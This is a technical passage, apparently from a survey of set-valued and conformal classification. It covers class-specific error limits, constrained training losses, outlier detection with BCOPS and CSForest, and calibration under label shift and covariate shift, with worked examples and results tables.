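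The method learns a function f(x), which is positive on the class 1 side, and the half-width ε of a band around f(x) = 0. The predicted set includes label 1 if f(x) ≥ −ε and label 0 if f(x) ≤ ε, so inputs with f(x) between −ε and ε get both labels. The goal of training is to keep this band as small as possible while limiting the errors in each class.

Counting errors directly makes the optimisation very hard, so the method uses a hinge loss, which grows linearly as an example moves to the wrong side. The signed margin m is f(x) for an example of class 1 and −f(x) for one of class 0. The set misses the true label when m < −ε, and such an example contributes max(0, 1 − ε − m) to the error limit. With ε = 0.5 and m = −3, a single error contributes 3.5. Wang and Qiao therefore retrain several times, weighting each example whose loss exceeded 1 in the previous round by the inverse of that loss,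 so that the example above counts as roughly one error.

If the classes overlap enough, the function that minimises the hinge loss over the whole population produces the same sets as Lei's best rule. With finite data, the error in a class can exceed the training limit by an amount that shrinks roughly as 1/√n_y, so Wang and Qiao advise setting the limit a little below the error level the user wants.

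In their experiments, they also reset the two cut-offs on a separate tuning set, as Lei had suggested. One experiment used images of handwritten digits, with 0, 6 and 9 in one class and 8 in the other. The training and tuning sets each had 800 images, 200 of them eights, and the error limit was 1% for each class.

| Method | Error, digits 0, 6 and 9 | Error, digit 8 | Two-label answers |
|---|---|---|---|
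| Two-boundary machine, original cut-offs | 0.05% | 0.56% | 8.3% |
| Two-boundary machine, reset cut-offs | 1.02% | 1.19% | 2.5% |
| Ordinary support vector machine, reset cut-offs | 1.00% | 1.25% | 2.6% |
| Kernel logistic regression, reset cut-offs | 0.98% | 1.25% | 3.5% |
| Random forest, reset cut-offs | 0.95% | 1.10% | 7.6% |

Resetting the cut-offs helped far more than the special training. The original cut-offs were much too conservative, and with new ones an ordinary support vector machine did about as well as the two-boundary version (the 0.1-point difference is within the standard errors). Special training mattered more in the simulations with curved boundaries, where the ordinary machine did much worse, but even there kernel logistic regression came close to the two-boundary machine.

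All the methods with reset cut-offs exceeded the 1% limit for the digit 8. The tuning step matches the error rate on the tuning set to the limit, without the n + 1 correction. A cut-off that excludes 2 of 200 tuning examples has an expected error of 3/201, or 1.5%, on new ones. The conformal threshold would exclude only one, for an expected error of 2/201, or 1.0%. The experiments also used the tuning set to choose other model settings, which the conformal guarantee doesn't allow.

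### Constrained training of two regions

Kalan, Deng and Hamidi (2026), in *Classification with Abstention Under Class-Conditional Error Constraints*, train a separate rule for each label. The rule h_y(x) equals 1 if the answer includes label y and 0 otherwise. They choose both rules from a given family, such as neural networks with a fixed architecture, to minimise the probability of including both labels, P(h₀(X) = h₁(X) = 1), while keeping the probability of excluding the true label, P(h_y(X) = 0 | Y = y), at or below α_y for each class. This is Lei's problem restricted to the family, except that both rules may exclude the same input. Kalan and colleagues assign such inputs to class 0, so their classifier gives no empty answers.

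The first learner counts errors and two-label answers exactly on n training examples. Its excess ambiguity is how far its rate of two-label answers exceeds the lowest rate possible within the family. With high probability, this excess is at most of order √(d/n), ignoring logarithmic factors, so four times as much data roughly halves the bound. Here d is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension of the family, the largest number of inputs that its rules can label in every possible way.

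No learner can improve on this rate for every distribution. The proof uses pairs of inputs in which one is slightly more typical of class 0 and the other of class 1. Someone who knew which was which could give every input a single label. But the differences are so small that n examples aren't enough to tell which is which in every pair, so a learner can meet the error limits only by letting the two regions overlap.

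The upper bound allows the learner to exceed each error limit slightly, by order √(d/n_y) up to logarithms. Some slack is unavoidable for a learner that makes no random choices. Suppose there are only two inputs, a and b, with 95% of class 0 at b and 95% of class 1 at a. Answering {0} at b and {1} at a gives exactly 5% errors in each class and no two-label answers. If the error in each class must be strictly below 5%, the learner must answer {0,1} at both inputs.

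Randomisation removes the need for slack. Suppose the error limit is 5% and a trained rule may exceed it by up to one percentage point. For each label, the learner keeps the trained rule with probability 5/6 and otherwise includes the label for every input, so that the label is never missed. Averaged over this random choice, the error is at most (5/6) × 6% = 5%.

### The additive and product losses

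Since exact counting is impractical for neural networks, Kalan and colleagues use two score functions, f₀ and f₁, and include label y when f_y(x) ≥ 0. They replace each count with a smooth or piecewise-linear loss φ, which rises with its argument and equals 1 at zero. The hinge version is φ(u) = max(0, 1 + u). For class y, the average of φ(−f_y(x)) must stay below α_y plus a small slack. There are two versions of the loss for two-label answers:

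- additive: max(0, φ(f₀(x)) + φ(f₁(x)) − 1)
- product: φ(f₀(x)) · φ(f₁(x)).

Both losses are at least 1 whenever the answer contains two labels, so their averages are upper bounds on the two-label rate. They differ when one label is clearly in the answer and the other is clearly out. If f₀ = 3 and f₁ = −1, the answer is {0}, as desired. The additive loss is 4 + 0 − 1 = 3, while the product loss is 4 × 0 = 0. The additive loss therefore penalises confident single-label answers. But it makes the problem convex for suitable models, such as linear ones, so training provably approaches the best solution.

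The experiments compare neural networks trained with each loss against Lei's method, which puts thresholds on nonparametric estimates of the label probabilities. The error limit was 5% in each class, and the results are averages over ten runs.

| Data | Two-label answers, Lei | Additive loss | Product loss | Class errors with the product loss (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC telescope, gamma rays and hadrons | 60% | 51% | 43% | 4.2%, 4.9% |
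| Vertebral column, normal and pathological | 35% | 31% | 26% | 4.7%, 5.4% |
| Phonemes, nasal and oral vowels | 56% | 53% | 45% | 5.5%, 4.8% |
| Electric motors, two operating conditions | 28% | 6% | 2% | 4.4%, 5.4% |
| Synthetic, two bell curves in ten dimensions | 60% | 51% | 41% | 6.1%, 5.2% |

The telescope data provide the strongest evidence. They contain 19,020 simulated events, and both average errors are below 5%. The two-label rate varied by two or three points between runs for Lei's method and the product loss. The vertebral data cover 310 patients, and each test set has about 30 normal cases, so one patient changes the error in that class by more than three points. The two-label rate varied by 10 to 12 points between runs.

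In the other four datasets, the product loss has an error rate above the limit for at least one class. Allowing more errors makes it easier to avoid two-label answers, so part of the improvement may come from exceeding the limit. On the synthetic data, a squared hinge loss reduced the error rates to 5.1% and 4.8% but raised the two-label rate from 41% to 44%. That is still well below the 60% for Lei's method, which had error rates of 4.9% and 5.1%.

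The comparison also changes both the type of model and how it is trained. Comparing against an ordinary neural network with a conformal threshold for each class would show how much the constrained training contributes. Kalan and colleagues don't include this baseline, and the digit experiment suggests that it could be a strong competitor.

### Two kinds of guarantee

The conformal guarantee holds for any model and any sample size, with no slack term added to the error limit. It guarantees coverage only on average over calibration sets, and it does not limit the number of two-label answers.

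Kalan and colleagues prove that, with high probability over the training data, the errors exceed their limits by at most a small amount and the two-label rate is close to the best in the family. But the slack depends on the complexity of the family and on a constant whose value the theorem doesn't give, so a user can't turn the guarantee into a firm figure such as 95%.

The √(d/n) result also applies to the learner that counts exactly, not to the networks in the table. For learners that use the substitute losses, the theory still limits class errors, again with slack. It shows that the substitute loss is close to its minimum, but it doesn't show that the actual two-label rate is close to its own minimum. The proof that training approaches the best solution covers only the convex additive case, which excludes these networks.

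A user can combine the two approaches by training f₀ and f₁ with the constrained method, fixing them, and calibrating on new examples. The conformal score for label y is −f_y(x), with a separate threshold for each class. The purpose of training is then to keep the sets small, while calibration provides the class-conditional guarantee. Because f₀ and f₁ need not rank the inputs in opposite orders, the calibrated classifier can return both labels for some inputs and the empty set for others.

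## Ambiguous and unfamiliar inputs

For an input halfway between the two classes, the error level alone can decide whether the answer contains both labels or neither.

### From both labels to neither

The table shows how changing the error level α for both classes affects the members of either class, using the earlier example of two equally common bell curves centred at −1 and 1.

| Error level α | Right single label | Wrong single label | Both labels | Neither |
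|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37.2% | 1.0% | 61.8% | 0% |
| 5% | 63.9% | 5.0% | 31.1% | 0% |
| 10% | 76.4% | 10.0% | 13.6% | 0% |
| 15.9% | 84.1% | 15.9% | 0% | 0% |
| 20% | 80.0% | 12.3% | 0% | 7.7% |
| 30% | 70.0% | 7.0% | 0% | 23.0% |

An input at 0.1 has label probabilities of 0.45 and 0.55. The classifier returns both labels for it when α is 5% and neither when α is 20%. At α = 20%, the inputs that get no label are the most ambiguous ones, those closest to 0.

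The switch happens at α = 15.9%, the error rate of the best forced classifier. That classifier picks the more likely label, so its threshold is 0 and it misclassifies the 15.9% of each class that falls on the wrong side. At this α, C0 ends at 0 and C1 starts there, so the set-valued classifier gives the same answers as the forced one.

The two figures are equal because the example is symmetric. If class 0 made up 95% of the population, the class-specific cut-offs would not change and the switch would still happen at 15.9%. The best forced classifier's cut would move to 1.47, and it would misclassify only 4.0% of all inputs but 68% of those in class 1.

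With a single limit on the total error, the switch from two-label to empty answers comes at the best forced classifier's error rate, even without symmetry. Both labels then share one threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, the answer is always the likelier label. A lower threshold produces two-label answers and a higher one produces empty answers. The unbalanced example therefore had 17 empty answers and no two-label answers at α = 5%, which is above the best forced classifier's error rate of 4.0%.

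Empty answers occur only if the two thresholds add up to more than 1. Sadinle and colleagues show that two-label answers occur only if the sum is at most 1, because the probabilities of the two labels, which add up to 1, must both reach their thresholds.

### Why an answer contains both labels

A classifier may return both labels because the classes overlap, because the model misses evidence that would separate them, or because the threshold is set conservatively. To compare these causes, suppose that some inputs have a second measurement that, within each class, is independent of the first and has the same distribution.

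| Cause | Measurements available | Measurements the model uses | α | Two-label answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real overlap | 1 | 1 | 5% | 31% |
| Weak model | 2 | 1 | 5% | 31% |
| Cautious threshold | 2 | 2 | 0.9% | 31% |
| None of the above | 2 | 2 | 5% | 7% |

The first two classifiers give the same answer to every input with the same first measurement, so nobody could tell from the answers that one is the best possible and the other ignores half the evidence. The remedy also depends on the cause of the ambiguity. New measurements are needed if the classes really overlap, better training if the model is weak, and a higher α or more calibration examples if the threshold is cautious.

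A user can investigate the cause of two-label answers by changing one thing at a time. If a better model gives fewer of them at the same α, some were due to the old model. Failing to find a better model doesn't prove that the classes overlap, because one may still exist. Hidden conditions, such as the batch protocol, can also add two-label answers when the thresholds have to allow for every condition.

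In a simulation from *Prediction and outlier detection in classification problems* (Guan and Tibshirani, 2022), the choice of score strongly affected how often a classifier returned both labels. Each input had ten features, but the two classes differed only in the first, where their centres were 0 and 3. One classifier scored each label by the estimated density of that class at the input, without comparing the classes. At α = 5%, it returned both labels for about 40% of the inputs from the two classes. A random forest trained to tell the classes apart almost never returned both at the same α, so real overlap between the classes did not cause the first classifier's two-label answers.

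### Filling the gap

Some users need at least one label for every input. Lei's version of the problem requires this but doesn't specify which label to assign in a gap. In the balanced example at α = 20%, assigning label 0 to the whole gap raises coverage of class 0 to 87.7% and leaves class 1 at 80%. The data provide no reason to prefer this to assigning label 1.

A less arbitrary repair uses a baseline, which can be any forced classifier h. The repaired classifier H† returns H(x) where H(x) contains a label, and h(x) where H(x) is empty. Coverage can only rise, because the repair never removes a label. Sadinle and colleagues also bound the cost. Let N be the region of empty answers and let A be the smallest expected size of any classifier that meets the error limits and always gives at least one label. Then

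A ≤ E|H†(X)| ≤ A + P(X ∈ N).

The first inequality holds because H† is itself such a classifier. The second holds because the repair adds one label wherever the answer was empty, so E|H†(X)| = E|H(X)| + P(X ∈ N). The original H has the smallest expected size when empty answers are allowed, so E|H(X)| is at most A.

With two labels, the repaired classifier achieves A exactly. When some answers are empty, none contain both labels, so after the repair every input has exactly one label. In the example, the expected size rises from 0.923 to 1. If the baseline picks the likelier label, coverage rises from 80% to 84.1% in each class. But the repaired classifier is an ordinary forced classifier and no longer marks any input as ambiguous. A user who wants ambiguous inputs marked should choose an α below 15.9% instead.

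With three or more labels, the gap can contain inputs for which several labels are about equally likely, and a single label would hide this. Sadinle and colleagues therefore propose a second repair, accretive completion, which lowers the thresholds step by step:

1. For each label, compute how much the expected set size would rise if its threshold fell by a small fraction of its starting value.
2. Lower the threshold that adds the least.
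3. Repeat until the thresholds add up to at most 1, at which point no answer can be empty.

They applied it to measurements of 150 iris flowers from three species, with a coverage target of 98% per species. The thresholds fell from 0.999, 0.585 and 0.660 to 0.376, 0.203 and 0.411. Every flower then got a single label, except one on the boundary between two species, which got both.

A larger experiment used handwritten digits from zip codes, with 7,291 training images and 2,007 test images. The model used the ten most similar training images, with a target of 95% coverage for each digit. Some test images got empty answers. After accretive completion, some of these images got several labels, and the examples in the paper are hard for people to read too. A baseline would have given each of these images one label. Coverage on the test images was 98%, with an average of 1.27 labels. The labels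 3 and 5 appeared together in 109 answers, and 4 and 9 in 55, while 0 and 7 never appeared together.

Accretive completion isn't needed for binary classifiers, since filling with a baseline already gives the smallest sets.

### Confident answers to unfamiliar inputs

Adding a label to an empty answer makes sense if the empty answers fall on ambiguous inputs. Guan and Tibshirani instead treat an empty answer as a useful warning that the input may be an outlier, which they define as an input whose true class is absent from the training data. Every available label is wrong for such an input.

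The classifier in the bell-curve example doesn't give this warning. Suppose an input has x = 10, nine standard deviations above the centre of class 1. It is far too high for class 0, so the test for label 0 rejects it. The test for label 1 rejects only inputs that look too much like class 0, so it accepts this one. The classifier therefore outputs {1}, and the estimated probability of label 1 is practically 100%. Ranking inputs by p(y | x) compares the classes only with each other, so an input that fits neither class well can still get a confident single label if it fits one much better than the other.

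An outlier can also differ from the known classes in a feature that the classifier doesn't use. In the ten-feature simulation, Guan and Tibshirani added outliers that resembled class 1 in every feature except the second. That feature didn't help the random forest separate the two known classes, and only 20% of the outliers got an empty answer.

One alternative is to check whether the input is typical of each class separately. The central intervals considered earlier do this, and they give an empty answer at x = 10 because neither interval contains that point. However, they also give two-label answers to a larger share of ordinary inputs. With many features, densities are also hard to estimate, and irrelevant features obscure the informative ones. In the simulation, the density method gave empty answers for 46% of the outliers.

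### Using unlabelled data from the target

Guan and Tibshirani's own method is BCOPS, short for "balanced and conformal optimized prediction sets". It learns what the outliers look like from unlabelled target inputs. The assumed target density is

p_target(x) = π₀·p(x | 0) + π₁·p(x | 1) + ε·e(x),

where π₀ and π₁ are the new class frequencies, ε is the share of outliers and e is their density. The class frequencies may change and outliers may appear, but the inputs within each known class must keep their distribution. This is label shift with an extra class.

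Subject to a coverage limit for each class, the method minimises the set size averaged with some weight μ(x) over the inputs. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best rule ranks inputs by p(x | y)/μ(x). The choice of μ gives three kinds of classifier:

- If μ is constant, the ranking uses the density of each class separately.
- If μ is the source density, the ranking is the same as by p(y | x).
- If μ is the target density, the result is the ideal version of BCOPS.

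When the weight is the target density, every label gets a low score where outliers are common. Suppose the target in the bell-curve example is 40% class 0, 40% class 1 and 20% outliers, which follow a third bell curve centred at 6. For 95% coverage, C0 still ends at 0.645, but C1 runs from −0.66 to 3.90 instead of having no upper limit. About 98% of the outliers get an empty answer, compared with none under the ordinary rule, and the overlap between C0 and C1 hardly grows. If only one input in a thousand were an outlier, C1 would end at 5.0, and 84% of the outliers would still get an empty answer.

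These figures assume that we know all the densities. In practice, BCOPS replaces them with a trained classifier and calibrates the result:

1. Split the labelled training data at random into two halves, and do the same with the unlabelled target inputs.
2. In each half, and for each class y, train a binary classifier to tell the examples of class y from the target inputs. Its output estimates p(x | y)/(p(x | y) + p_target(x)), which ranks inputs in the same order as p(x | y)/p_target(x).
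3. To answer a target input, score it with the classifier trained on the other half. Score the n examples of class y in the input's own half with the same classifier.
4. Compute the p-value for label y: one plus the number of these examples that score no higher than the input, divided by n + 1.
5. Include label y if the p-value is at least α, rounded down to a multiple of 1/(n + 1). If no label passes, the answer is empty.

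If the input belongs to class y, its score is exchangeable with the scores of the n examples, because the classifier that produced the scores was trained on none of these inputs. Coverage is therefore at least 1 − α in each known class, regardless of the new class frequencies and the number of outliers. As with split calibration, this guarantee holds on average over repeated samples.

There is no such guarantee for detecting outliers. If outliers look exactly like class 1, no method can tell them apart. Guan and Tibshirani prove only that the average set size on the target approaches the optimum as the data grow, if the classifiers estimate the density ratios accurately. They also note that BCOPS can give empty answers where the known classes overlap. With no outliers in the target, the ideal version of BCOPS is the ordinary rule, which at α = 20% leaves 7.7% of inputs without a label in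 the balanced example. Guan and Tibshirani recommend a small α partly for this reason.

### How many outliers BCOPS finds

The simulation used 1,000 training examples and 1,500 target inputs, a third of which were outliers. The error level was 5%.

| Method | Outliers with an empty answer | Known inputs with the right single label | Coverage, classes 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density of each class | 46% | 57% | 96%, 97% |
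| Ordinary random forest | 20% | 94% | 94%, 95% |
| BCOPS with random forests | 84% | 95% | 96%, 97% |

In the 2019 preprint of the same paper, Guan and Tibshirani also tested BCOPS on records of computer network connections. The training data contained normal traffic and two kinds of attack, and about 3.5% of the 180,000 test connections were attacks of other kinds. An ordinary random forest gave the right label to 99.999% of the familiar connections but classed more than half of the new attacks as normal. BCOPS gave an empty answer to 97.3% of the new attacks and the right label to 99.94% of the familiar connections. They could set the error level as low as 0.05% because the familiar classes were easy to separate.

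A user normally has no labelled outliers to measure the detection rate with, so Guan and Tibshirani estimate it by subtraction. Suppose 98 of 1,000 target inputs get an empty answer. If an estimated 900 inputs belong to known classes, and 2% of known inputs get empty answers, known inputs account for 18 of the 98. The remaining 80 come from the estimated 100 outliers, which gives an estimated detection rate of 80%.

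The method estimates class frequencies by counting how many target inputs fall in regions typical of each class, assuming that outliers never fall there. If some do, it counts them as members of a known class and overstates the detection rate. The estimate is therefore least reliable for the outliers that are hardest to detect.

Wrong labels in the training data are another weakness. De Farias and de Castro (2025), in *Effects of label noise on the classification of outlier observations*, replaced a share of the labels with random ones and ran BCOPS on two simulated datasets and on handwritten digits. Coverage was mostly maintained, and in the two-class simulation it stayed stable until about 40% of the labels were random. But the share of outliers with empty answers dropped sharply in all three experiments as the share of random labels rose from 0 to 10%.

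This probably happens because the mislabelled examples lower the thresholds. With two classes and 10% random labels, about 5% of the examples labelled 1 belong to class 0, and their scores for class 1 are very low. A threshold that excludes the lowest 5% then excludes few correctly labelled examples, and many outliers score above it. A user who checked only coverage wouldn't notice the problem.

### A forest that uses all the data

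BCOPS trains each classifier on half the data. Han, Xu and Guan (2024) avoid this with CSForest, introduced in *Conformalized Semi-supervised Random Forest for Classification and Abnormality Detection*. They use the same model of the target as BCOPS but call it "generalized label shift". Unlike the assumption Masserano and colleagues call by that name, it has no nuisance parameter.

CSForest trains thousands of decision trees on random resamples of the data. Each tree learns to separate the known classes from one another and from the unlabelled target inputs, which it treats as an extra class. To test label y for a target input, the method compares the input with every training example of class y, each time averaging the scores from only the trees trained on neither. The p-value is how often the input scores at least as high as the example, and y stays in the answer if the p-value is at least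 α.

The guarantee is weaker because each comparison uses a different set of trees. The proof gives coverage of at least 1 − 2α, or 90% when α is 5%. In the experiments with outliers, the measured error rate for known classes was between 4.9% and 5.1%.

Han and colleagues trained on some of the classes in three image collections and tested on all the classes. The table shows the share of test images whose predicted set of labels included a wrong one. For outliers, which are images from classes left out of training, any label counts as wrong.

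| Images | CSForest | BCOPS | Ordinary random forest | Density of each class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 9.1% | 23.7% | 33.8% | 89.0% |
| Clothing (FashionMNIST) | 26.6% | 38.1% | 51.4% | 66.6% |
| Objects and animals (CIFAR-10) | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 4.8% |

The training data for the digits contained only 0 to 5. In a 2023 version of the paper, Han and colleagues report that CSForest gave empty answers to more than 89% of the images of 6 to 9, compared with slightly under 75% for BCOPS. When the target sample had only five images of each digit, CSForest still gave empty answers to about 40% of the outliers, while the density method gave a wrong label to about 95%.

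### When there is no batch of target data

Both methods need a batch of target inputs to make predictions, and the prediction for one input depends on the others in the batch. A doctor who sees one patient at a time has no such batch. For this case, Guan and Tibshirani suggest using the source density as the weight but never letting it fall below a fixed value c. Far from the training data, p(x | y) is then small compared with the weight, so every label scores low. They leave choosing c and testing the idea to future work.

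Another option is a separate check for unfamiliar inputs. Akhtar and Tanveer (2026), in *Mitigating Class-Tail Undercoverage in Medical Vision-Language Models under Clinical Shift*, add one to models that classify medical images using text descriptions. The check gives each image an unreliability score, such as its typical distance from the nearest reference images, and compares it with the scores of held-out familiar images. If too few of the familiar images score as high, the system defers the case instead of building a prediction set. It also defers when the prediction set is empty.

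Akhtar and Tanveer choose among several scores by how well each predicts the model's mistakes on validation images. Ambiguous images cause mistakes too, so a deferral doesn't necessarily mean the image is unfamiliar. Calibration can limit how often the check defers familiar images if new familiar images are exchangeable with those held out for calibration, but it can't guarantee that the check will defer images from an unfamiliar source.

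## Changes in class frequencies or in the mix of inputs

Suppose a rule covers 99% of class 0 and 19% of class 1. If class 0 makes up 95% of the population, marginal coverage is 0.95 × 99% + 0.05 × 19% = 95%. If the two classes become equally common, marginal coverage falls to 0.5 × 99% + 0.5 × 19% = 59%, even though the distribution of inputs within each class hasn't changed.

### Why class-specific thresholds survive label shift

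A classifier with 95% coverage in each class doesn't have this problem. Let P stand for probabilities on the source and Q for probabilities on the target. Under label shift, the inputs within each class keep their distribution, so

Q(Y ∈ H(X) | Y = y) = Q(X ∈ C_y | Y = y) = P(X ∈ C_y | Y = y) ≥ 1 − α,

Q(Y ∈ H(X)) = Σ_y q(y) · Q(Y ∈ H(X) | Y = y) ≥ 1 − α.

The first line shows that coverage within each class is the same on the target as on the source. The second line averages over the two classes, and the result holds for any class frequencies q(y). If the user sets a different error level for each class, marginal coverage on the target is at least 1 minus the larger of the two levels.

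The proof treats the two regions as fixed. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift*, make the same argument for thresholds set from data. A target example of class y is still exchangeable with the calibration examples of class y, so the class-conditional guarantee holds for any sample size, and the user needs no data from the target distribution.

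With two classes, the best sets also remain the best, because they depend only on the class densities. However, the probability that a single-label answer is wrong changes with the class frequencies. In the bell-curve example, 60% of {1} answers are wrong when class 1 is rare, compared with 7% when the classes are equally common.

### Reweighting the calibration scores

Podkopaev and Ramdas also study a method that guarantees only marginal coverage on the target. It pools the calibration scores of all classes and weights each example of class y by w(y) = q(y)/p(y). If the source has 95% class 0 and the target has equal classes, the weights are 0.53 for class 0 and 10 for class 1.

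To test label y for a new input, the method adds one more entry to the list, with weight w(y) and the highest possible score. The threshold is the smallest score at which the running total of the weights reaches a fraction 1 − α of the total weight. With equal weights, this is ordinary split calibration.

The user has to estimate the target frequencies from unlabelled target inputs. Podkopaev and Ramdas use a method that Zachary Lipton and colleagues proposed in 2018, which needs only a forced classifier. Let t be the share of true 1s that the classifier labels 1, and f the share of true 0s that it labels 1. Both come from labelled source examples, and label shift doesn't affect them. If s is the share of target inputs that the classifier labels 1, then

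s = q(1)·t + (1 − q(1))·f, so q(1) = (s − f)/(t − f).

For example, with t = 80%, f = 10% and s = 38%, the estimated frequency of class 1 is (38 − 10)/(80 − 10), or 40%. An error of one percentage point in s changes this estimate by about 1.4 points. With a poorer classifier, with t = 15%, the same error would change the estimate by 20 points, and if t equalled f, the estimate would be undefined. With more classes, the coefficients of the corresponding equations form a matrix, which must be invertible.

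If the weights are exact, marginal coverage on the target distribution is at least 1 − α. With estimated weights, coverage only approaches this level as the data used to estimate them grow, and the proof also requires that the running total does not jump at the threshold. Podkopaev and Ramdas tested the method on white wines of three quality grades, whose frequencies changed from 10%, 40% and 50% to 40%, 50% and 10%. Coverage was well below the desired level without weights, close to it with the true weights, and slightly lower with estimated weights.

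Reweighting the scores restores coverage, but it doesn't correct the model's probabilities, which still reflect the source frequencies. The correction follows from Bayes' rule:

q(1 | x) = w(1)·p(1 | x) / (w(0)·p(0 | x) + w(1)·p(1 | x)).

The rules in the table were built for the two bell curves with 95% of the source data in class 0, but the two classes are equally common in the target data.

| Rule | Coverage of class 0 | Coverage of class 1 | Marginal coverage | Two-label answers |
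|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold, no weights | 98.7% | 24% | 61% | 0% |
| One threshold, weighted scores, source probabilities | over 99.9% | 90% | 95% | 56% |
| One threshold, weighted scores, corrected probabilities | 95% | 95% | 95% | 31% |
| One threshold per class | 95% | 95% | 95% | 31% |

In this case, reweighting at best gives the same sets as class-specific thresholds, which don't require any knowledge of the target. Reweighting gives smaller sets when the target classes are unequal. If 80% of the target were in class 0, the third rule would give both labels to 17% of inputs instead of 31%, but it would cover only 80% of class 1.

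Podkopaev and Ramdas compared set sizes in a simulation with three overlapping classes and a 90% coverage target. With about 350 calibration examples and no shift, class-specific thresholds gave larger sets than a single threshold. After a shift, their sets were about the same size as those from reweighting with the true weights. With about 100 calibration examples, class-specific thresholds again gave larger sets, because each class had few examples. For a binary classifier with enough examples of both classes, class-specific thresholds are usually the safer choice.

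### Weighted calibration for covariate shift

Under covariate shift, the probability of each label given the input stays the same, but the distribution of inputs within each class generally changes, so class-specific thresholds lose their coverage guarantee. In the balanced bell-curve example, an input at 0.8 gets the answer {1}, which is right 83% of the time. If a clinic sees mostly patients with inputs near 0.8, its coverage will be close to 83% instead of 95%.

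Input-conditional coverage would survive covariate shift, for the same reason that class-conditional coverage survives label shift, but no useful method can guarantee it for every distribution. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, instead correct marginal coverage with the density ratio

w(x) = q(x)/p(x),

which measures how much more common an input is on the target than on the source.

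Suppose we have n calibration examples from the source and one new example from the target, but have forgotten which is which. The joint density if example i is the new one is

q(x_i)·p(y_i | x_i) · Π_{j≠i} p(x_j)·p(y_j | x_j) = w(x_i) · Π_j p(x_j)·p(y_j | x_j).

The last product runs over all n + 1 examples and is the same for every i. The probability that example i is the new one is therefore w(x_i)/Σ_j w(x_j). Without a shift, this is 1/(n + 1), as in the proof for split calibration. A shift makes the new score more likely to be one whose input is relatively common under the target distribution.

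The threshold is again the smallest score at which the cumulative weight reaches a fraction 1 − α of the total weight. The total includes the weight of the new input, whose score the method sets to infinity because the true label is unknown. If the density ratio is exactly right, marginal coverage on the target distribution is at least 1 − α. Multiplying all the weights by the same constant does not change the threshold.

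### A weighted threshold by hand

Suppose 80% of a general hospital's patients are under 65 and 20% are older, while the shares at a clinic for the elderly are 40% and 60%. A younger patient has weight 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 and an older one 0.6/0.2 = 3. The calibration set has nine patients from the hospital, and the user wants 80% coverage. The score is 1 minus the model's probability for the true label.

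| Score | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age group | under 65 | under 65 | under 65 | older | under 65 | under 65 | under 65 | under 65 | older |
| Weight | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 |
| Running total | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 5 | 5.5 | 6 | 6.5 | 9.5 |

Ordinary calibration uses the eighth of the nine scores, 0.55, as its threshold. For a new patient under 65, the total weight is 9.5 + 0.5 = 10, and the running total first reaches 80% of this at a score of 0.75, which is the threshold for weighted calibration. If the model gives the two labels probabilities of 0.65 and 0.35, their scores are 0.35 and 0.65. Ordinary calibration then returns only the more likely label, while weighted calibration returns both.

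For an older patient, the total weight is 12.5 and the cumulative weight has to reach 10. The nine calibration patients have a combined weight of only 9.5, so the threshold is infinite and the classifier returns {0,1}. Older patients are common at the clinic, but the hospital's data include too few of them for the classifier to exclude a label.

The same weights work with a separate threshold for each class. By Bayes' rule,

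q(x | y) = w(x)·p(x | y)·p(y)/q(y).

The ratio p(y)/q(y) is constant within a class, so it cancels when the weighted procedure is applied to each class's calibration examples separately. The procedure then gives class-conditional coverage on the target distribution, but each threshold is set from fewer examples.

### What weighting achieved with real data

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the marginal version on 1,503 noise measurements from aircraft wing sections, with five input variables. The outcome is a number, so the method returns an interval rather than a set of labels, but the weighting is the same. They simulated a covariate shift by resampling the test data and repeated the experiment 5,000 times with a 90% coverage target.

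| Method | Test data | Average coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary calibration | not shifted | 90.2% |
| Ordinary calibration | shifted | 82.2% |
| Weighted, true density ratio | shifted | 90.8% |
| Weighted, estimated density ratio | shifted | 91.0% |

To estimate the ratio, they trained a classifier to distinguish source inputs from target inputs. If the classifier gives an input probability r of coming from the target, that input's weight is r/(1 − r). Logistic regression and random forests both gave 91.0%. This is an easy test for logistic regression because the simulated shift had exactly the form it assumes.

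Coverage varied more from one split to the next with weighting than without a shift. A common rule of thumb for the effective number of calibration examples is

(Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i².

The nine patients above have an effective number of 9.5²/19.75, or 4.6. Tibshirani and colleagues ran ordinary calibration on unshifted data, using only as many examples as the effective number in their weighted experiment. Coverage varied almost as much as it did with weighting, so the loss of effective data explains the extra variation.

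### When the density ratio is wrong, very large or undefined

An inaccurate ratio calibrates the classifier for the wrong population. Suppose the user believes that 40% of the clinic's patients are over 65, when the true figure is 60%. A rule that covers 99% of younger patients and 89% of older ones has 95% coverage in the assumed mix but only 93% at the clinic. The error grows with the difference in coverage between the groups.

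Very large ratios cause a different problem, even if they are correct. A label can be excluded only if the new input's weight is at most a fraction α of the total weight. With 999 calibration examples of average weight 1 and α = 5%, every input with a weight above about 53 gets both labels. At slightly smaller weights the threshold is finite, but it may depend on a handful of calibration examples.

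If the source data contain no examples from some region that the target contains, the ratio there is undefined and the theorem doesn't apply. For example, suppose patients over 90 make up 10% of the clinic's patients but are absent from the hospital's data, and the classifier has 95% coverage for everyone else. Overall coverage could then be as low as 0.9 × 95% = 85.5%. Returning {0,1} for every patient over 90 removes this risk, but the user first has to notice that the hospital's data contain no such patients.

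Software can hide a lack of source data. In the wing experiment, random forests sometimes estimated a probability of 1 that an input came from the target, which makes the estimated weight infinite. Tibshirani and colleagues avoided this by keeping the estimated probabilities between 0.01 and 0.99, so no weight could exceed 99. This keeps the weights finite, but in a region without source data, a weight of 99 is no better justified than any other.

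### Guarantees for a single calibration set

Weighted calibration guarantees coverage only on average over calibration sets. A stronger guarantee, called "probably approximately correct" (PAC), requires that with probability at least 1 − δ over the calibration data, the resulting classifier has an error rate of at most α. Using the largest of 59 scores as the threshold, as described earlier, is a PAC method with α and δ both at 5%.

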